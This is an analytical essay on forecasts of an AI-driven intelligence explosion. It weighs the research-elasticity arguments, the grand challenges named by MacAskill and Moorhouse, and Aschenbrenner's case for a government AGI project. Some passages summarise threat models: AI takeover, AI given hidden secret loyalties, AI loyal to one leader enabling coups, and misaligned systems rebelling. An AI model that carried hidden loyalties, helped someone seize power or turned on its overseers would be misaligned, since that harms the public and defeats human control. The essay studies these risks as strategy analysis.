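If physical inputs stay fixed (P = 1), ten times as much thinking raises effort 2.7-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 3.26-fold. No amount of thinking can raise it more than about 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). With λ at 0.75, progress becomes at most about 2.5 times as fast, and the gain then fades as ideas become harder to find.

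For each assumption, the table uses the conservative scenario, in which AI thinking grows ten-million-fold over the decade. The figures come from solving MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation with effort rising steadily.

| Assumption about research | Rise in total research effort | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is all that counts | 10,000,000-fold | about 280 |
| Elasticity of 1, physical inputs fixed | about 80,000-fold | about 170 |
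| Elasticity of 0.5, physical inputs fixed | about 3.3-fold | about 18 |

A thousandfold error in the growth of AI lowers the first row from about 280 years of progress to 125, which is still more than a century. Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the result from about 170 years to 18. With fixed physical inputs, the elasticity has to be above roughly 0.72 for progress to reach ten times its normal speed even briefly, and about 0.84 for it to stay there for a decade. So the forecast requires an elasticity fairly close to the one assumed in the paper's footnote, though it doesn't require thinking to be a perfect substitute for experiments.

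Some evidence supports a lower value. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which weak performance on one holds back the whole. Jones cites earlier estimates covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which imply an elasticity of about 0.5 for the median field. But those estimates came from differences among the people working together on a project, not from differences in the amount of thinking and equipment, so they are only suggestive about AI and laboratories.

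Jones also notes that a computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast, because other tasks became the limit. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from one improved skill, but MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast AI that would take over nearly all the thinking in research, including choosing what to calculate.

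In Jones's model, a laboratory that no longer has to pay for thinking can spend the savings on equipment. If wages are 70 per cent of the budget, the money available for physical inputs rises 3.3-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, total effort could then rise about elevenfold, compared with 3.3-fold if the savings were not spent on equipment. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ, progress would initially run about six times as fast. That is a large acceleration, but it is less than a century in a decade, and it would require the world to produce more than three times as much laboratory equipment as soon as the money became available.

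AI research has its own bottleneck, the computing power needed for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the sceptic's argument. AI researchers could get more out of each experiment at first, but further ideas would then need more and more computing power, and progress would slow if the supply stayed constant. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power at leading AI laboratories. In a version of its model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, which means that extra research effort can hardly make up for a shortage of computing power. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, AI could improve with much less extra hardware. This matters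 even to the conservative scenario, which assumes that algorithms improve steadily for ten years while training runs stay the same size.

### Simulation, better experiments and faster fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to worries about physical limits. Each changes a different part of the calculation.

They argue that simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science, robotics and even the social sciences, and that AI researchers could extract more from existing data. In the formula, this reduces the 30 per cent share of research that depends on physical inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed physical inputs, that share would have to fall below 5 per cent before progress could run ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar process within AI research, where better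 AI steadily shrinks the proportion of tasks that only people can do. But it leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it doesn't show whether AI could overcome that limit too.

Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying rules or have plenty of measurements. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures. They estimate that this would have taken experimenters millions of years. They note that it mostly predicts a protein's final shape and does not fully explain how the protein behaves. Jones uses AlphaFold to support the opposite conclusion, because its huge gain on one part of drug design has not by itself made the whole process much faster. Both descriptions are accurate. A technology explosion would need many such systems, covering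 most of the slow steps in a field.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make experiments far more productive. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones and analysing the results. Large gains are plausible in fields where people now run many poorly chosen tests, but there must be some limit to how much anyone can learn from a single clinical trial or particle accelerator run. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how large the gains could be.

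They add that bottlenecks would create strong incentives to build more laboratories. People could switch to running experiments directed by AI scientists, and robots could take over later. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 620-fold rise in research effort would need at least 190 times the present physical inputs by the end of the decade, whether through more equipment or better use of it. Building on that scale would probably need the early stages of an industrial explosion, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to come after the intelligence explosion. In that case, the century of progress would still come, but later and with more warning.

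MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI researchers would have advantages that no number of extra people could supply. A system could train for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics only five years old, or combine expertise from many fields at once. This is a reason to think each unit of AI effort might be worth more than the calculation assumes. It would not raise the ceiling, because when the elasticity is low, equipment limits progress even if thinking is unlimited.

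Their remaining reply is that the slowest field does not set the pace for the others. They argue that there could be a century of progress overall with none in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology moved fast enough. Jones disagrees, because an economy needs many different things at once and its overall growth depends most on the areas that improve slowly. Bottlenecks within each field would therefore combine with bottlenecks between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this in a footnote, where they warn that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. Farming, for example, makes up less than 1 per cent of US output after enormous gains in productivity.

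This disagreement is partly about what a century of progress means. The equation measures an average across the whole economy, but the crises that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe come from particular inventions, such as new weapons or conscious software. A few fast-moving fields could produce some of those inventions while the average rose only modestly. And a century of progress in mathematics would not necessarily speed up weapons development as much, if building and testing weapons took as long as before.

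## Why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many crises at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade is likely, then ask what would happen if governments kept working at their old speed. They think fast progress poses a particular difficulty because people would have to make many large decisions quickly and could reverse few of them, though they do not claim that it is worse overall than slow progress. They also argue that some of the preparation has to begin before AI is good enough to help with it.

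### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that every discovery, invention and political idea of the years from 1925 to 2025 had come in the decade after 1925. On that timeline, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

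Science and technology would speed up, but people would still think, learn and negotiate at the old speed, and many institutions would keep to their old calendars. This is *asymmetric acceleration*. If people sped up too, the same events would simply follow one another faster, and the acceleration wouldn't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the technological change of the past century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a small example from 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

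The argument needs only that crises would come closer together, and the Cuban example in the thought experiment is better evidence for that than for each crisis being over in a day. Faster science would not have made Soviet ships cross the Atlantic in a tenth of the time, so a similar crisis might still have taken about 13 days. A crisis gets shorter only when the technology involved speeds it up, as missiles did when they cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to minutes. But faster science would have led to more such crises, involving weapons that officials had had less time to understand.

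### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a *grand challenge* if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the distance between the bottom and top of their scale. The bottom is immediate, painless human extinction, and the top is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

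Suppose extinction scores 0, the best future scores 1,000, and the current expected score is 100. A decision that raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point then lowers the expected score by one point, which is just enough to qualify.

This definition is wider than the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. It includes smaller losses, such as a totalitarian regime permanently seizing 1 per cent of all resources. It also depends on how likely outcomes are, so a worldwide dictatorship that people had a tiny chance of overthrowing would be a grand challenge even though it left humanity's potential intact. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to that period. Opportunities count as well, so a society that failed to share out great new wealth could be mishandling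 a grand challenge even if nobody became worse off.

Nobody can measure a tenth of a per cent of the value of the future, so choosing which challenges to list takes judgement. That threshold is also low, since ten challenges that only just met it would together matter as much as one that changed the value of the future by 1 per cent. The length of the list indicates how widely leaders would have to spread their attention, but not how dangerous the decade would be.

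### How the challenges arise

Some of the challenges come from cheaper or more plentiful means of destruction. Cheaper gene synthesis would let less skilled people engineer a pathogen, and one release could kill most people on Earth if countries had not prepared heavily. Engineers can already build drones the size of a bumblebee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An industrial explosion could also multiply nuclear arsenals. New defences can be dangerous too, because a state with reliable missile defences could attack without fear of retaliation and might feel pressure to do so before its rivals had the same protection.

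Other challenges arise because AI could let powerful people act without anyone's cooperation. Dictators have always relied on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders or change sides. A 2025 paper on coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, describes leaders replacing staff with AI that is loyal only to them, developers hiding secret loyalties in systems they sell to the military, and a few officials keeping exclusive access to the best AI for planning and hacking. AI that could run an army for a dictator could also run one for its own ends. Most writers on AI safety concentrate on this takeover risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it substantial but leave the details to others.

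Some decisions could lead to the kind of lock-in Karnofsky described. A regime could store its values in AI systems, copy them exactly, and have the systems enforce them. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. Whoever first built industry in space could turn a brief technological lead into enormous wealth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think settled star systems would be easy to defend.

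Moorhouse has since studied part of the space problem with Jordan Stone and Avi Parrack. According to Forethought's summary of their paper, they see about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that the first mover could gain a decisive strategic advantage by locking others out. Permanent dominance from an early move into space therefore looks unlikely, but a 5 per cent chance easily passes the 0.1 per cent test.

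AI systems could also raise moral questions that society has no settled way to answer. If some of them are conscious, treating them as property might be a great wrong. But if each copy had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would hold most political power. Companies would have reasons to obscure whether AI systems have feelings, since people want companions that seem to have them and owners want workers that deny it. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that nobody building these systems has described how people and AI would live together, and added, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

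Finally, some developments would weaken people's ability to deal with all the others. Highly persuasive AI could spread falsehoods, and people who learned to distrust it might then ignore good advice too. Persuasive AI could also correct false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months.

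The solutions to several of these problems conflict, so a government that dealt with each problem separately could easily make another one worse. Merging the leading AI projects into one might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put more power in fewer hands. Legal rights might give AI systems less reason to rebel, but also more resources if they did.

### How many would be open at once

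MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how many challenges would overlap, but the number depends on how often challenges arrive and how long society takes to deal with each. If a century brings ten grand challenges at even intervals, one arrives every ten years. If each takes 15 years to deal with, an average of 1.5 are open at a time.

Now suppose all ten arrive in a single decade, one a year. If each still takes 15 years, all ten are open at the end of the decade. If society learns to deal with each in five years, about five are open at a time from the middle of the decade onwards. To get back to 1.5 open at a time, society would have to handle each in 18 months, ten times as fast as before.

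Real challenges would arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrived at random, a society with an average of 1.5 unresolved challenges at a time would face five or more at once about 2 per cent of the time, or roughly two years in a century. If the average were five, it would face five or more at once over half the time.

AI could shorten the response, but probably not all parts of it equally. Suppose research and analysis take ten of the 15 years and AI makes them ten times faster, while elections, negotiations and treaty ratification still take the other five. Each challenge then takes six years, and about six are open at a time. Responses could also become slower, because the challenges would compete for the attention of the same ministers, lawyers and scientists.

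The figure of ten is only an illustration, and real challenges would differ greatly in size. Doubling the number would double every result. Whether challenges pile up depends mostly on how much faster they arrive compared with how much faster society deals with them. Someone who accepts the compression premise but expects AI to transform government as quickly as it transforms science has little reason to expect a pile-up.

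### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, is the only problem that needs solving in advance. They argue that if alignment fails, AI will take control and the other challenges will no longer matter, while if it succeeds, AI can solve the rest. On this view, people should concentrate on alignment and leave everything else until later, a strategy known as deferral.

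MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, they see little point in hiring many more chemists now to search for drugs by hand. They would also mostly defer work on nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule, and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They still want a few experts in these technologies, which could affect other challenges.

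But some challenges will come before AI is able to solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence developed later would then belong to that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than takeover by AI alone, because AI helping powerful people can use their money, staff and authority from the start. This is a strong argument against leaving such challenges to later AI, because it holds however capable or well-behaved that AI turns out to be.

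The best chance to influence other challenges comes early, even though they may arrive late. For example, countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years. James Tillman has since applied similar reasoning to AI itself. According to Forethought's summary, he argues that today's choices about how AI behaves could persist in far more powerful models through training data, company routines, users' habits and public expectations.

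Some preparations take years. Treaties need long negotiations, politicians and company heads serve terms of several years, and people who don't already understand a subject may not have time to learn it once events speed up. Leaders may also ignore good advice. Officials can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his main worry about how future society might treat conscious AI was that people wouldn't care what was right, rather than that they wouldn't know, and he compared this to factory farming.

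One reply is that people can make some bargains only before they know who will win. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to sign such a deal.

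The winner would also have less reason to honour a bargain it had already signed. Without enforcement, the bargain would be weakest when the loser needed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible is very hard and hope that AI could help. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill later applied the same preference to AI systems, proposing to train them to be risk-averse so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

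Some readers reject the whole list because they think that takeover by AI is the default outcome, that nobody has shown how to align a superintelligence, and that the other challenges will therefore hardly ever arise. If the chance of takeover is 90 per cent, preparing for a world still under human control is useful in one future out of ten, compared with nine out of ten if the chance is 10 per cent. The work is nine times less valuable at the higher estimate, which is a good reason to put most effort into preventing takeover but not to drop everything else. Those readers would add that the surest way to prevent takeover is not to build superintelligence at all, and that this would remove most of the other challenges too.

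### What Forethought wants done now

Few people in 1925 could have named the main problems of the following century, so MacAskill and Moorhouse favour preparations that would help with many challenges, including unforeseen ones. They want developers to build AI tools for checking claims, forecasting and negotiating before the intelligence explosion begins, since having these even a few months sooner could matter a great deal. They also want governments to remove rules that, in early 2025, made it hard for American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs to use the best publicly available AI models. They suggest that AI researchers organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that break agreed limits. Researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

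A gradual acceleration might never produce an obvious moment to act, so MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on one in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill uses such a trigger in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), which proposes that the United States commit beforehand to pause development of the most advanced AI for a month once an expert panel decides that the intelligence explosion has begun. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on new weapons, space resources, digital beings and the protection of democracy.

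One month is very little time for an agenda that would normally take decades, though MacAskill says the delegates could extend the convention and much of the drafting could happen beforehand. He also accepts that the plan suits only an explosion lasting months or a few years. The delegates would meet too late in a faster one, and ordinary politics could probably cope with a slower one.

Forethought's more recent work pays particular attention to how AI systems behave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had already discussed what an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do if the two conflicted. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, published in spring 2026, lists its ideas roughly in order of the authors' enthusiasm. The first is an independent organisation that would test whether AI models are honest, act for the good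 of others and refuse the right requests, and would hold developers to their own published rules. The second is automating research on large strategic questions, the kind of research Forethought does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend these preparations partly as insurance. They say much of the work takes few resources, and that waiting for proof that an explosion is coming would leave no time to prepare. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the arguments for runaway AI progress in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, and says people should instead work on present problems such as poverty, disease and rising authoritarianism. His criticism matters most for measures that would be useful only in an explosion, such as voting rules for digital minds, and less for limits on what a leader can do with an automated army, which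 someone worried about authoritarianism today might also want.

Critics who fear AI takeover complain that Forethought does too little to stop the intelligence explosion. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* continues a dispute about a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its author accused MacAskill of "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". MacAskill denied this, saying that he regards massive acceleration as the key challenge, though he expects a milder explosion from software alone than some others do.

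MacAskill and Moorhouse want a slower explosion but do not call for a general halt. One suggestion is that the United States and its allies build a lead large enough to let them slow down at the most dangerous stage, while promising to share power and benefits with those behind. Another is compulsory safety testing, which they thought would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it would help countries that ignored it. Parrack has since argued that the United States could probably slow down and still compete with China, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI, although that advantage could shrink if export controls failed.

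MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest beginning the intelligence explosion sooner. If developers make some improvements to AI software early, while people still do most of the research, fewer will remain for AI to make before it runs short of computing power. Suppose software could become a thousand times more efficient before reaching that limit. If developers had already achieved a hundredfold gain, AI could add only another tenfold by improving its own software. They argue that the fastest period would then be less extreme, and people would have longer to use good AI advice before facing the hardest decisions.

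Trying to use up the easy improvements before the feedback loop starts could go badly wrong, because nobody knows how good AI has to be to start the loop, and developers might set it off by accident. The proposal also conflicts with the argument about time lags. Treaties, elections and training take years, and an explosion that began two years earlier would leave two fewer years for them.

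## National-security calls for a government-led AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that AI would fit a century of advances in military technology into less than a decade. He concentrates on the race between the United States and China, one of many problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse later drew from a similar forecast. He expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, in an effort he calls "The Project". This would be a *government-led AGI project*, a state-run or state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

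Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. He says OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, an account Dubach repeats in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will produce superintelligence within about a year. He says superintelligence will then speed up all research, including weapons research, so a lead of a few years or even months will decide who holds military power. In his view, private companies cannot protect such a system from foreign spies and their chief executives should not command it, so the government will step in. A reader who doubts that a century of progress will fit into a decade can still accept parts of this argument, especially the concern about espionage.

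### A hundred million AI researchers

The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many AI researchers a laboratory could run in 2027. Aschenbrenner expects companies to own tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour to use. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from one of OpenAI's best models, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of roughly 170 million people working day and night. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million, then sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million people.

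A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers at the time. Aschenbrenner assumes that about a million times as much research effort would make AI algorithms improve ten times as fast. Algorithms were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year, which compounds to about a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. He expects automated researchers to achieve that gain in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up research tenfold. This seems cautious, since the allowance for duplicated work that MacAskill and Moorhouse use would give a speed-up of about 30,000 times. But Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck, and if it is the limit, a larger workforce would help little. He argues that AI researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs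 and running only the most informative tests could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Only the top of that range gives a tenfold speed-up by itself. He expects the rest to come from small-scale experiments, better intuition about what will work, and efficiency gains that free up computing power for more tests.

Like Karnofsky, he accepts that people would remain the bottleneck until AI could do the whole job. He thinks the hardest parts might delay full automation by a couple of years.

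All of this concerns AI software, and none of it requires the compression premise. Aschenbrenner relies on that premise when he predicts that a billion superintelligent systems would do the next century's research and development within years. He supports this mainly with a thought experiment of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse later used, in which the inventions of the twentieth century are made in less than a decade. He expects robotics to delay this by a few years at most. But engineers have to build and test new weapons, so his numbers for AI research are little evidence of how fast weapons would improve.

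### How long a lead has to be

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, his main military example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a ground war lasting 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

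The comparison with the Gulf War depends on the premise that technological progress will accelerate. If military technology advances ten times faster than usual, a lead of two to three years amounts to 20 to 30 years of progress at the usual pace, the same gap as in that war.

Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. A tenfold speed-up is not enough for that, because three months would be worth only two and a half years of ordinary progress. Turning three months into a 20-year gap would take an 80-fold speed-up. His claim about months relies on the intelligence explosion itself, in which a few months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. The better system might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. Whether it could do so depends mostly on how well the rival has protected its computers.

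A research lead gives a military advantage only once it produces deployed weapons. The Gulf War coalition had already built its guided bombs and better tank sights and trained its soldiers to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply the new weapons in huge numbers. If those factories come well after superintelligence, as Davidson and Hadshar's account suggests, a rival could catch up or attack in the meantime.

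Nuclear weapons make a decisive lead even harder to achieve. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could let one country destroy another's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. Better sensors would find submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and missile defences would stop any remaining missiles. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent. But if 300 nuclear missiles met the same defence, three would get through, enough to destroy three cities. The attacker would need to be almost certain of stopping every missile, and could never rehearse against the other country's actual forces.

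### Why he thinks companies cannot do it

Aschenbrenner's argument about security depends least on how fast science moves. He thought in 2024 that China could easily steal AI companies' algorithms, or copy a trained model by stealing its *weights*, the numbers that make it up. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, so it might build bigger data centres and use the stolen algorithms to overtake the Americans. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories greatly improved their security.

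AI would be worth stealing even if it never compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade. A model that found weaknesses in software would interest any intelligence service. Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. His evidence supports the narrower claim that companies need state help with vetting staff, guarding buildings and detecting spies. Defence contractors already receive such help while remaining private.

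His own plan is closer to that than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. In the chapter *The Project*, he says the government need not nationalise the laboratories, and might work with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He expects the leading companies to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

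Aschenbrenner's case for government command depends largely on what superintelligence could do. If it were as powerful as he expects, a company's chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather trust courts, elections and the constitution, which have restrained American governments for centuries, than the boards of young companies. But he also lists generals who refuse illegal orders among these restraints, and he warns that in a Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence, robot soldiers would obey perfectly and so remove the risk of a coup. An American president with the same soldiers would also face fewer refusals, so putting the government in command to protect the country from a chief executive would not by itself protect it from a president.

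He also argues that ordinary regulation would be too slow. Officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run over an ambiguous safety test, while hearing reports that China had stolen the model. He concedes that regulation might work if AI developed more slowly. He is confident that a government project would make these decisions better than competing start-ups would, but not that it would make them well.

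Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the state will take over whether or not anyone approves. But he also recommends a takeover, since in the same chapter he calls The Project the only sane option and says an earlier start would be better. The forecast and the recommendation need different evidence. He supports the forecast with the Covid pandemic, when American officials dismissed the danger for weeks and Congress then spent more than 10 per cent of national income. That is a reason to expect a late and dramatic response, but it doesn't show that the government would create a merged national laboratory. *Against Aschenbrenner* and some other critiques argue that such forecasts help bring about the race they describe.

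### The proposal reaches Congress

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar recommendation. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, and it reports every year. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

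The proposal's details were less like the Manhattan Project. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed partnerships with companies and gave no specific investment strategy. As quoted by a reader in the forum discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the recommendation would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The contracts would give the companies money and a guaranteed customer but would not require them to merge or hand over command, so the recommendation does little to address Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives.

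By February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners, the new Trump administration and Congress both preferred light regulation of AI but were keen to outcompete China. Competition with China is enough of a motive for a member of Congress to support the commission's plan without expecting a century of progress in a decade, as long as AGI seems valuable enough to want before China gets it.

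*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the AI-security advisory company Gladstone AI, examines how a national project might work. After a year of study, Gladstone AI warned that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. The report cites the commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto". It begins with spying and sabotage, the part of the case for a national project that does not depend on rapid progress, and warns that such a project would be difficult to set up and secure. A single national site would be easier to guard than several companies, but it would give spies and saboteurs one obvious target.

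### Why winning might not be worth it

Several critics accept that superintelligence would bring enormous military power, and argue that this makes a race to build it a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and governments act rationally to survive. But they argue that if both are true, China has good reason to fear an American lead and might go to war to prevent one. A race would also leave less time to make sure people could control the system, and whoever did control it might gain enough power to undermine democracy at home.

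Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, whereas supporters of a race usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether a country would want to race even if its rival held back. The numbers below illustrate how much each outcome might be worth to one of two countries.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a trust dilemma | 1 |

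If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by holding back. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI or be attacked on the way, each country prefers mutual restraint to winning. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice once a country thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival could therefore make a large difference in this second case, a trust dilemma, but in the first, a prisoner's dilemma, they would help only if cheating also brought a penalty.

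Aschenbrenner thinks victory could be very valuable because he expects a long lead to make it safe. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still win, while one only two months ahead could not pause without risking defeat. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Once America was clearly going to win, he would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the benefits, partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. China would have to trust America to keep that promise after winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse found the same difficulty in bargains made before a race.

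He also describes the main reason a long lead might not be safe, which is that countries falling behind would have "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. They would want to disable the leader's data centres before it could build drone swarms or missile defences that put it permanently out of reach, and this incentive would grow as the leader neared victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

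Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centre their plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this threat. They expect that if one major power tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, for example with cyberattacks. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They say they are describing how states could deter one another, not calling for attacks. If they are right, rivals might disrupt a visible national project before it reached its goal.

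Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to notice a dangerous project and act in time. That would be hard if superintelligence followed within a year of automated AI research, since most of the progress would be in software developed inside guarded buildings. A government unsure how far its rival had got might strike too early or too late. Damaging a data centre also achieves little if the owner keeps copies of the model elsewhere. Aschenbrenner considers a lead valuable because progress would be so fast, but that speed would also make this deterrent less reliable.

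The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, that nobody can win the race, because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people and the winner would lose control along with everyone else. He would rather countries build powerful but controllable AI tools for particular purposes. If he is right, a government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building superintelligence, even before any treaty. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. All these replies depend on governments recognizing the danger of superintelligence as clearly as its potential benefits.

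### From state interest to state control

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok agrees with Aschenbrenner about much of the technology and disputes only that a government takeover will follow. In *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, he finds it believable that companies will spend a hundred times more on AI, that this will be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition.

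Aschenbrenner's own examples support Tabarrok's case. Boeing built the B-29, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb, but it remained a private company and later used its military experience to make airliners. A government that considers a technology vital can buy it, restrict its export or station security officers in the factory. The Manhattan Project was unusual because no company was selling the technology beforehand. AI companies already have customers, investors and staff who could resist a merger, and their civilian income pays for much of the research, which Washington might prefer not to fund itself.

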